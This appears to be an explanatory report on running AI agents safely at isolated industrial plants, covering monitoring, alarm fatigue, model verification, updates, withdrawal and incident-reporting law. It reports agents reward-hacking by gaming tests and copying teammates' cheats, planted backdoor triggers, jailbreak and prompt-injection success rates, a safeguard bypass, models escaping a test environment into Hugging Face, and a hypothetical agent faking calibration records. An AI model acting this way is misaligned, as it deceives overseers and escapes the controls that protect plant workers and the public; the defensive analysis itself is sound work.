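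CISA and its partners suggest starting with fixed limits and, as the plant gains experience, moving towards anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour. If the agent usually writes about 20 setpoints a day with a standard deviation of 4, an alert above 32 would catch an agent stuck in a loop, but not a single setpoint with the wrong sign. It could also miss a slow change if the software keeps updating the normal range.

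### Most alarms will be false

CISA's principles tell plant owners to compare a system's false positives with how often real problems occur (the base rate). When real problems are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

Suppose the resin plant's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, counting every historian query and document search, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, meaning it would at least spoil a batch. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

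Harmful actions per day: 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2

True alarms per day: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or one every five or six days

False alarms per day: 1,999.8 × 0.01 ≈ 20

An engineer who checks every alarm will see about 110 false ones for each real problem, and by the second week will probably be dismissing them without checking. The monitor also misses about seven harmful actions a year. Few of the guards in the tests above did this well. A guard that caught 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would produce 200 false alarms a day.

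The plant can do much better by checking only the actions that change something. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are setpoint writes, and these include all the harmful ones.

| | All 2,000 actions | Only the 20 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checked actions that are harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| True alarms | One every 5.6 days | One every 5.6 days |
| False alarms | 20 a day | One every 5 days |
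| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 48% |

The monitor's accuracy hasn't changed, but about half of its alarms now flag real problems. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes only writes do harm. If half of the harmful actions were bad advice that an operator then followed, checking writes alone would find one real problem every 11 days and miss all of the bad advice. An engineer should therefore also read a random sample of the advice.

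### People as monitors

The monitor's alarms also compete with the plant's own for operators' attention. The main guides on alarm systems are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British industry guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for large plants with central control rooms: an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console, and no more than ten in any ten minutes during an upset. More than ten is called an alarm flood. The average rate gives an operator about ten minutes to understand an alarm, act on it and see the process respond.

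One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so the monitor's 20 daily false alarms would use 14% of the operator's allowance. The IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller plants to set their own targets, and the resin plant's target should be lower because its operator may also be loading drums. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that a newer edition of EEMUA 191 adds material on remote sites.

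Operators stop responding to alarms at rates not far above the target. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, or two to three every ten minutes. Alarms come much faster during a flood. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* describes an Ohio refinery where more than 3,700 alarms sounded in the 12 hours before a fire that killed two workers. The flood, about 51 alarms every ten minutes, delayed operators' responses to critical alarms. The board asked ISA to add targets for individual floods to its standard. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA agreed, but the work was still open in May 2025.

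Both guides use "alarm" only for events that require the operator to act. A flag on an odd historian query doesn't require that, so it should go into a queue for the process engineer to read in the morning. Only held or suspicious writes should appear on the operator's screen.

Operators may also come to rely on an agent that is usually right. CISA and its partners warn that they may then miss what the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment without it. The warning comes without data, but some of the best-known experiments on such reliance come from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students whose aid usually announced such events responded correctly to only 59% when it failed to, although their instruments showed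 the same information. Some also followed the aid's advice when the instruments plainly contradicted it.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer. If control rooms are similar, the resin plant's operators will still know how to open the cooling valve but may be slower to work out that they need to. Running one shift a month without the agent would give them practice.

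The plant can also measure whether its operators check what they approve. Once a week, the harness could show a deliberately wrong proposal, such as "80 to 82" after a request to lower the temperature. The gateway would be set to reject it whatever the operator does. If operators approved 20 of the 52 wrong proposals shown in a year, the confirmation step would be catching only about 60% of such errors. Operators should know about the tests, and managers shouldn't punish anyone for the results, or people will start rejecting good proposals to be safe.

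### Agents that check one another

Since people get tired and bored, a plant owner may want agents to check each other's work. But a large experiment suggests that agents can learn bad habits from work they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade this. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

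Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", 59 also cheated.

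The same thing could happen with paperwork in the resin plant. Suppose maintenance agents have to enter a calibration reading for each thermometer, and the form accepts any number close to last month's. One agent enters last month's number without waiting for a technician to take a reading. Other agents learn to fill in the form by reading completed ones, so they start doing the same, and soon the records show a full set of calibrations that no technician has done.

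Vaid's results suggest some precautions. The form should accept a reading only if it matches the instrument's own log, so that a copied number fails. Agents should start each task in a new conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Warnings need to come early. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate's warning if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record also seems sensible, though Vaid has not tested it.

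The choice of model may matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, small open-weight models of the kind a small isolated plant might use, copied cheats. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not carry over to maintenance forms. The result is still a good reason not to count one agent's approval of another's work as an independent check.

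### Would the plant know what happened anyway?

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that many plants can't explain their incidents even without AI. Lee writes that too many organisations cannot establish what happened, when or why, because they monitor only their office networks or have spent so little on monitoring the plant. Adding software that makes its own decisions will make the causes even harder to find.

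According to Dragos's *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, 30% of the cases the company was called to in 2025 began as unexplained operational problems, such as inconsistent readings, for which nobody had collected the necessary data. Dragos also found that 56% of organisations can't see anything below the boundary between their office and plant networks, according to *Dragos Releases 2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review Report*, a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's security information service.

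Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), an earlier version of Lee's argument, recommends the company's own monitoring product. Its cases come from companies that needed help, so they probably overstate how common the problem is. Lee reports that companies with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in 5 days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Part of that difference may be because companies that can afford such monitoring also have better backups and more staff.

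The central claim doesn't depend on those numbers. An investigator can't recover a temperature that nobody recorded, regardless of who sells the recorder. But Lee may be too pessimistic about the effect of AI. When a control-room operator changes a setpoint, the historian records the new value but not the reason, and the operator may have forgotten the reason by the time anyone asks. An agent's prompt, documents and tool calls can all be saved. A plant that saves them could have more information about its agent's decisions than about its operators', even if the agent's stated reasons are unreliable. A plant that had no useful records before it installed the agent should first fix its record-keeping.

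### Who does the reviewing

The person who reviews the agent's records should not lose a bonus if the agent is switched off. In many plants the obvious candidate is the process engineer, who understands the reactor but may report to a manager whose main target is resin output. The engineer can do the weekly review if somebody outside production checks a sample and can suspend the agent's access without the production manager's consent. At a large company, the corporate safety department could do this. The integrator knows the software best, but it may have a conflict of interest because it sold the agent and may want to sell more.

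A reviewer should draw the sample from the controller's log and look for the matching entries in the harness's log. A sample drawn from the harness's log could never include a command that the harness had failed to record.

A site with 60 employees has enough staff time for this if it is selective. If the monitor checks only writes, it raises two or three alarms a week, which take perhaps 40 minutes to review at 15 minutes each. Comparing 100 commands a month with the historian, at two minutes each, adds about 45 minutes a week. The log comparison is automatic, and following up mismatches and printing the hash might take another 15 minutes. The total is under two hours a week. If the monitor checked all 2,000 actions, staff would spend five hours a day on false alarms alone.

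Outside review is harder for a small site to arrange. Two small companies that don't compete could lend each other an engineer for a day twice a year, under a confidentiality agreement. An insurer might also send a reviewer. A plant that can't spare two hours a week and arrange for an occasional outside reviewer should not let the agent write setpoints, but its engineers could still use the agent to study exported data.

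## Testing, updating and withdrawing a model nobody outside can reach

Eventually, someone reviewing the agent's records will find a fault in the model itself. The provider of a hosted model can correct such a fault for every customer at once, but at an isolated plant someone has to carry in a new version, test it and choose when to install it. The plant may also never hear about faults found elsewhere.

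### Checking the file

To run an open-weight model at the resin plant, an engineer would download the file on an office computer, check it there and carry it across the air gap, preferably on a write-once disc. The compressed Gemma 4 model that Köhle and colleagues used is 20 gigabytes, which fits on one Blu-ray disc.

The engineer first checks the model file's signature. The provider hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds. The engineer hashes the downloaded copy and uses the provider's public key to confirm that the result matches the signed hash. If a single parameter has changed, the check fails. The public key should come by a separate route, because anyone who could replace the file on a download site could probably replace a key stored beside it.

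A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the provider signed it, but not that training was free of tampering. If an attacker had corrupted the training data, the provider would sign the model without knowing. A compressed or fine-tuned copy is a new file that the original signature doesn't cover, so whoever made the copy has to sign it, and the plant has to trust them too.

The engineer next scans the model files for malicious code. Some model formats can contain programs that run when other software opens the file. The safetensors format avoids this by holding only numbers and labels. Many models also come with a template, a short program that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. The engineer should read the template, because a sentence hidden there would reach the model with every request. No scanner can reliably find bad behaviour stored in a model's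 billions of parameters.

CISA and its partner agencies advise plant owners to require a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a product, and to ask vendors about the supply chain of any AI models inside. The resin plant's list might look like this:

| Component | Example entry | When the plant needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, release date and hash of the original file | To match a provider's warning |
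| Changes to the model | Compressed by the integrator, then fine-tuned on 2,000 plant requests | To judge whether a warning about the original applies |
| Software that runs the model | Version numbers, including the graphics driver | To match an ordinary security advisory |
| Harness and tools | Version 2.4, with three tools | To reproduce an error |
| System prompt | Version 7 | To restore the same behaviour after a failed update |

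### Hidden behaviour and official evaluations

A model can behave normally until a trigger phrase in its input sets off a hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues, working with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed in 2025 that about 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need to publish only a few hundred web pages that end up in the training data.

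The trigger in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish. A behavior that a saboteur could use, such as raising setpoints and explaining the change plausibly, may be much harder to plant. But Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to write insecure code in response to a trigger could keep doing so after ordinary safety training.

The plant is unlikely to find a trigger by testing. A ten-character code of letters and digits, for example, has 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take over 100,000 years. The controller's own range check is better protection because it works whatever was in the training data.

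Plant owners considering a Chinese open-weight model can consult evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

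Those models are now old, and the evaluator isn't neutral. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, who calls relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". One of the American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, but the announcement gives no separate score for it, so a plant choosing between gpt-oss and DeepSeek can't tell from these figures how much safer gpt-oss would be.

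Later evaluations are less lopsided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI also found heavy censorship in the Chinese-language answers of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which is a good reason to test a model in every language the control room uses.

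None of these findings is evidence of a planted trigger. A model that obeys an instruction hidden in a manual may simply have poor defences. A plant's engineers can test for that by hiding an instruction such as "raise the setpoint to 82" in 100 test documents and counting how often the agent tries to comply.

### Acceptance tests

CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple tests that engineers can repeat quickly, then moving to realistic equipment outside production. Only after that should the plant test the AI on the production system. In the resin plant, the stages could be these:

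| Stage | Set-up | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 500 requests from past shifts, with no equipment connected | The model loses minus signs or refuses emergency questions |
| Simulator | The agent handles upsets in a simulated reactor | It cools the vessel so far that unreacted material builds up |
| Hardware in the loop | A spare PLC controls the simulated reactor | The PLC counts in tenths of a degree, so "78" means 7.8 °C |
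| Shadow running | For a month, the agent makes proposals in the real plant that nobody carries out | It misunderstands the night shift's abbreviations |

The engineers should set the pass marks before they see any results. Even then, testing will miss some rare faults. If the model reverses the sign in 1 of every 1,000 commands, a test of 500 requests has only about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of revealing it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 requests.

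Once the model passes its tests, the plant pins the version by setting the server to load only a file with the recorded hash. This stops an integrator from installing an untested update from a laptop, even one described as minor.

### A frozen model in a changing plant

Pinning the version keeps the test results valid for that model, but it also keeps the model's known faults. The plant can change too. If it buys raw material from a new supplier and fits a larger cooling valve, the old tests no longer reflect how the reactor runs. CISA and its partners list such production changes among the causes of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate over time. Staff who fill in the management of change form should therefore record whether a process change affects the agent and which tests the plant needs to repeat.

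Suppose the plant installs a model at the start of the year and updates its software at the end of months 6 and 12. At the end of month 1, the provider discovers the fault that reverses the sign of 1 command in 1,000. The agent issues 600 commands a month, so it gets an average of 0.6 wrong. Testing a new version takes a month.

| What happens | When the corrected model starts work | Expected wrong commands after month 1 |
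|---|---|---|
| The provider publishes a correction at the end of month 2 | End of month 6 | 3 |
| The provider publishes it two weeks before the end of month 6 | End of month 12, because testing isn't finished in time | About 7 |
| Nobody tells the plant | Whenever it happens to replace the model | About 7 a year |

If the plant learns of the fault in month 1, operators can work around it until the new version is ready. They could type the temperature they want, such as 78 °C, instead of asking for a change of 2 degrees. The gateway could then reject any proposal that differs from the number they typed.

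Plants handle security patches in much the same way. Until the next planned outage, they protect the equipment by other means, such as blocking the network port an attacker would use. Dragos sorts flaws in industrial equipment into those to fix now, those to fix at the next opportunity and those that may never need fixing.

But an isolated plant has less reason to delay correcting a faulty model than to delay patching a controller, because the air gap keeps most attackers from reaching a security flaw but doesn't protect the plant from a reversed sign in the model. The resin plant also doesn't have to stop the reactor to update the agent, because the PLC can hold 80 °C by itself while an engineer installs the new model. If the tests are finished in month 3, the plant should install the correction then.

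The plant should still run the tests. A security patch may change only a few lines of code, which the vendor can list, but a new model may differ in every parameter, and even a narrow correction can have side effects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new guard model that blocked a reported way around Fable's safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A similar correction might make a control-room agent refuse an emergency question it used to answer.

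If the new version performs badly, the plant needs to return to the old one. It should keep the previous model, system prompt, tools and settings together, since nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt. It should also clear any notes the new version left for later tasks. A rollback also brings back the old faults, so operators would have to go back to typing target temperatures.

### How a warning could reach the plant

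A warning can still reach an air-gapped plant by phone or by email to an office computer, but the sender first has to know that the plant exists and which model it runs.

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners ask AI vendors to disclose any indication that a product "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action". This request is broader than the usual duty to report security flaws, which would not cover an error such as a reversed sign. The principles are voluntary, so the plant owner should require this disclosure in its contracts with the integrator and any AI vendor, with a deadline of perhaps five working days.

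CISA's public advisories for industrial equipment name the affected product and versions, rate the severity of the flaw and suggest what to do until a patch is ready. Language models have no equally well-established system for ordinary faults. A similar notice for a model could list the hashes of the affected files and warn that copies derived from them may have the same fault. It could describe the fault, such as "reverses about 1 in 1,000 relative changes", and recommend typing target values instead. With a bill of materials, the process engineer could check within minutes whether the notice applied.

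There may be no record of who runs a downloaded model. Suppose Google publishes a model, a stranger compresses it and posts the result on another site, and an integrator installs that copy at ten plants. Google can count downloads from its own page, but it has no list of the plants. Under an Apache licence, neither the stranger nor the integrator has to report this to Google.

The integrator is best placed to keep a contact register listing each plant's model version and two people to call. It should test the phone numbers twice a year, because process engineers change jobs. Some plant owners will object that anyone who stole the register could find every plant with a known fault. Those owners could instead have someone check public notices every Monday, which requires no central list but fails if that person is on holiday and has no deputy.

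### Withdrawing a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to restrict access to them. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

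The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that such a narrow bypass should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted at the time, so outsiders could not fully assess its reasons.

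A plant whose agent used Fable would have lost access without notice on a Friday evening and gone without it for nearly three weeks. Other Claude models kept working, but the plant would have had to test one before trusting it with a setpoint. It would have faced this problem whether or not the order was justified. A plant with a hosted agent needs to be able to run without it the same night it loses access.

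A provider cannot withdraw an open-weight model in this way. It can take down its own download page, but every existing copy will still work. Its last chance to correct the model for everybody is therefore before it releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls.

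A proprietary model can also be out of its developer's reach. Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* states that Google cannot remotely access or shut down what customers run on its air-gapped system. Google presents this as an advantage. *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) explains that some customers want it because they fear that dependence on foreign suppliers could expose critical services. The June order probably did little to ease that fear.

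By contrast, a machine running the connected version of Gemini on a customer's premises has to keep exchanging a signal with Google to prove that its software is intact, according to Google Cloud's documentation. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the signal returns. If the plant's internet cable were cut, the agent would therefore stop half an hour later, even though the model is in the same building.

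In April 2026, the American cloud company Cirrascale announced another design, which runs Gemini on a single server that can operate fully disconnected. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says the model exists only in the server's volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. Tampering also shuts the machine down, and it then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To update the model, a customer can connect the server to Google over a private link or have Cirrascale replace the whole machine. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gives a similar account, also based on Driggers's statements.

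The erasure protects Google from theft, but it is a poor way to recall a faulty model. Only someone inside the plant can cut the power, and the faulty version will keep running until they do. The same power cut might also stop the reactor's cooling pump, so the plant could lose the model and the pump together. A buyer should ask how a disconnected plant reloads the model and how long that takes.

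### Expiring licences and remote shutdown

A provider could build an expiry date into a sealed model. Somebody would have to carry in a renewal code every year to keep it running, and the provider could refuse to issue one for a version with a serious fault. A model found faulty one month into its licence would then run for at most another 11 months instead of indefinitely. The provider could also use each renewal to warn the plant about lesser faults.

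This wouldn't work for a downloaded open-weight model. Its licence could state an expiry date, but the file would still run after that date, and anyone able to edit the software around it could remove a built-in check.

Plant owners have good reasons to dislike expiry dates even on sealed models. The provider might go out of business, or a government might forbid it to renew the licence. The date could also fall in the middle of a hot reaction. Three conditions would make expiry tolerable:

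- The plant gets its first reminder 90 days ahead.
- At the end of the batch in progress on the expiry date, the agent loses permission to write setpoints but can still answer questions.
- An independent firm holds a spare renewal code and releases it if the provider disappears.

Under the second condition, a possibly faulty model keeps giving advice, so the provider should be able to require a complete stop for the worst faults. Even a complete stop should wait for a safe stopping point.

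Remote shutdown is harder to justify than an expiry date. It would stop an agent within minutes, while an expiry date might take months, but it needs a connection, so the plant would have to give up its air gap. Anyone who stole the provider's credentials could also switch off the agents at a thousand plants at once.

Supporters of remote shutdown could argue that switching off an agent is usually safe, as it would be at the resin plant. CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Where a plant can do this, its own staff can switch off the agent as soon as a warning arrives, so a reliable phone number for receiving warnings is more useful to an air-gapped plant than a remote switch.

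If a waterworks could not supply water without its agent, that dependence would be a more serious problem than the licence terms, because a broken graphics card could stop the agent as suddenly as the licence could. Running one shift a month without the agent would reveal the dependence early.

### Deleting the old version

When the plant retires a model, an engineer should first revoke the agent's keys so that no forgotten copy can write to the controller. The engineer then deletes the model file from the server, the test computer and the backups, and gets written confirmation that the integrator has deleted its copies. A model fine-tuned on the plant's records may retain parts of the recipe, so the plant should guard any stray copy as carefully as the recipe itself.

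It is worth keeping one copy of the old model offline, in a locked cabinet, for as long as the plant keeps the agent's logs. If a customer complains next year about a batch from this spring, an investigator can load that model and repeat the request. This may be impossible with Cirrascale's appliance, because the old version disappears when Cirrascale replaces the server. User sessions also disappear by default, so the plant has to save its logs on another machine.

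## Incident reporting when only the plant can see the incident

A provider can warn other users about a fault only after someone reports it to the provider. When the fault appears at an air-gapped plant, only people with access to the plant's records can do that. Whether the law requires them to report it depends on the type of event, and one event can be of several types.

### Four kinds of event

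In the earlier dark-resin example, the agent lowers the reactor from 80 to 78 °C to try to correct the colour. The new value is within the permitted range, and the control-room operator confirms it. But the new supplier's raw material reacts more slowly and builds up in the vessel. Four hours later, the operator returns the setpoint to 80 °C and the built-up material reacts all at once. The safety instrumented system acts at 95 °C, but too much material is already in the vessel. The pressure rises until the relief valve lifts, vents 30 kg of flammable vapour above the roof and closes again. Nobody is hurt, and the plant scraps the batch.

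| Kind of event | Definition | Does the reactor event qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Process-safety incident | An unplanned release from a process, or an event that makes safety equipment act to prevent one | Yes |
| Cyber incident | In US law, an event that jeopardises data or computers "without lawful authority"; in EU law, one that compromises data or the services that depend on it | No in the US, because the agent had permission; probably not in the EU |
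| AI incident | An event in which the use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm | Yes, because the plant lost a batch |
| Near miss | An event that caused no harm but could have | Yes as regards injury, no as regards property |

The definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, which calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard", according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar and requires reports only of a "serious incident", which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

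Suppose instead that the operator notices after half an hour that the cooling water is carrying away too little heat, stops the feed and lets the material react safely. There is no release, and no safety equipment acts. Nobody exceeded their authority, so it isn't a cyber incident in the US. No harm follows, so it is an AI hazard and not an AI incident. The event fits only the last definition in the table, that of a near miss, and the laws that cover near misses define them more narrowly than engineers do. The US process safety rule covers events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, and half an hour's build-up might only have spoiled the batch. The EU's cyber security directive, NIS2, covers near misses that threatened data or services.

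When an agent gives bad advice and a person follows it, but no relief valve lifts, no law requires anyone to report the event to the authorities. These are also the least harmful events to learn from, since the fault in the model is the same as when the valve does lift.

Even when there is harm, the operator's role can make it unclear whether the incident must be reported. The European Commission's draft guidance counts indirect causes, such as an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. By that reasoning, an agent that misleads an operator indirectly causes the resulting harm. But the guidance excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", and an integrator could argue that the operator should have checked the raw material. That argument is weak because people are known to approve suggestions from a system that is usually right,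 so the error is hardly unexpected.

### Who has to report, and how soon

The AI Act uses "provider" for both the company that trained the model and the company that supplies the finished AI system under its own name. At the resin plant, the integrator supplies the system. If the plant's own engineers build the agent, the plant owner is also the system's provider.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom, and how soon | Status in December 2026 |
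|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | Plant owner | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Integrator first, then the authorities; immediately | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Integrator | The same | National authority; 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | In force, with little to apply to yet |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Serious incident involving the model | The EU's AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 |
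| NIS2 (EU) | Plant owner | Significant cyber incident | National cyber authority; warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report in a month | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturer of the software or device | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | National and EU cyber agencies; 24 hours, then 72 | Applies from 11 September 2026 |
| Seveso III (EU) | Plant owner | Major accident with dangerous substances | National authority; as soon as practicable | In force through national laws |
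| CIRCIA (US) | Plant owner | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA; 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | Final rule pending |
| OSHA process safety management (US) | Nobody | Event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | Plant owner starts an investigation within 48 hours and keeps the report for five years | In force |
| Chemical Safety Board rule (US) | Plant owner | Release causing death, serious injury or substantial property damage | The board; 8 hours | In force |
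| SB 53 (California) | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incident" | State emergency office; 15 days. Any suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer of a frontier model | The same | State government; 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |

This summer, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's sections on high-risk systems, including Article 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so Article 73 probably has almost no effect until they apply.

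Many agents will remain outside the Act even then. A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a private waterworks that installs an agent in 2026 might have no duty to report the agent's failures in 2030. Replacing the model can change every answer the agent gives, but it would be hard to say whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

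The resin plant's agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes water, gas, heating and electricity but not chemicals. An agent at a waterworks is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus excludes from that definition systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or better performance, but includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that a vendor sells to save chlorine would therefore be high-risk if it could put a dangerous amount in the water. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus moves the reporting duty into machinery law.

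The main US cyber rule for infrastructure is not yet in effect. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. It missed its legal deadline by more than a year. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

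### Duties that depend on facts the provider doesn't have

Under Article 72, an integrator that supplies a high-risk system must collect data on how it performs after installation. The plant owner may provide this data, and behind an air gap there is hardly any other source. Article 73's deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the company that must report it becomes aware of it, so the integrator's 15 days don't begin if the plant tells nobody.

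Article 26 will partly fix this once it applies. The plant owner will have to tell the integrator about an incident immediately, or report it to the authority itself if it can't reach the integrator. When the plant owner built the agent, the company that must report also holds the records, which is the best arrangement the Act offers for an isolated site.

None of these steps requires anybody to tell the company that trained the model. The national authority has to inform the European Commission, which could then question the provider, but that is an indirect way to report a fault such as a reversed minus sign. The Omnibus may create a more direct one. It requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, and its exemption for open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose models. On its face, an integrator that builds a high-risk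 agent on Gemma would need an agreement with Google. It is unclear how that would work for a model anybody can download, but such an agreement could sensibly include a promise to pass on incident reports.

A model's provider has its own duty under Article 55, but only if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

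operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Google reported training the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If it used the same amount for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold. Google would then have no Article 55 duty for the model, whatever happens at the resin plant, unless the Commission designates it anyway. The thresholds in California's and New York's laws are higher still, at 10²⁶ operations. A large proprietary model such as Gemini, run air-gapped on the plant's premises, is much more likely to pass these thresholds.

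For models above the EU threshold, the code of practice on general-purpose AI sets out the details. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the 15-day deadline for serious harm runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. Learning of that involvement is harder than learning of the incident. Google, for example, might read in a newspaper that a reactor in Belgium had vented and have no reason to connect it with Gemini.

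The rule could reward providers for not looking, since a provider that learns of no incidents never has to report. The code helps prevent this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must monitor the media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear channel for reports. A process engineer at an isolated plant can use that channel from an office computer, but the provider still depends on the engineer choosing to report.

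Providers' reporting duties are uncertain even when they can see the whole incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that state law may not have required OpenAI to report it. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent's honest mistake about raw material fits none of the four categories.

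European law may reach further. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. OpenAI also filed a report in the EU about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that unintended behaviour without measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected. Both companies can search their records for the answers, but Google could not answer the same questions about an air-gapped plant.

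### The reactor incident under each law

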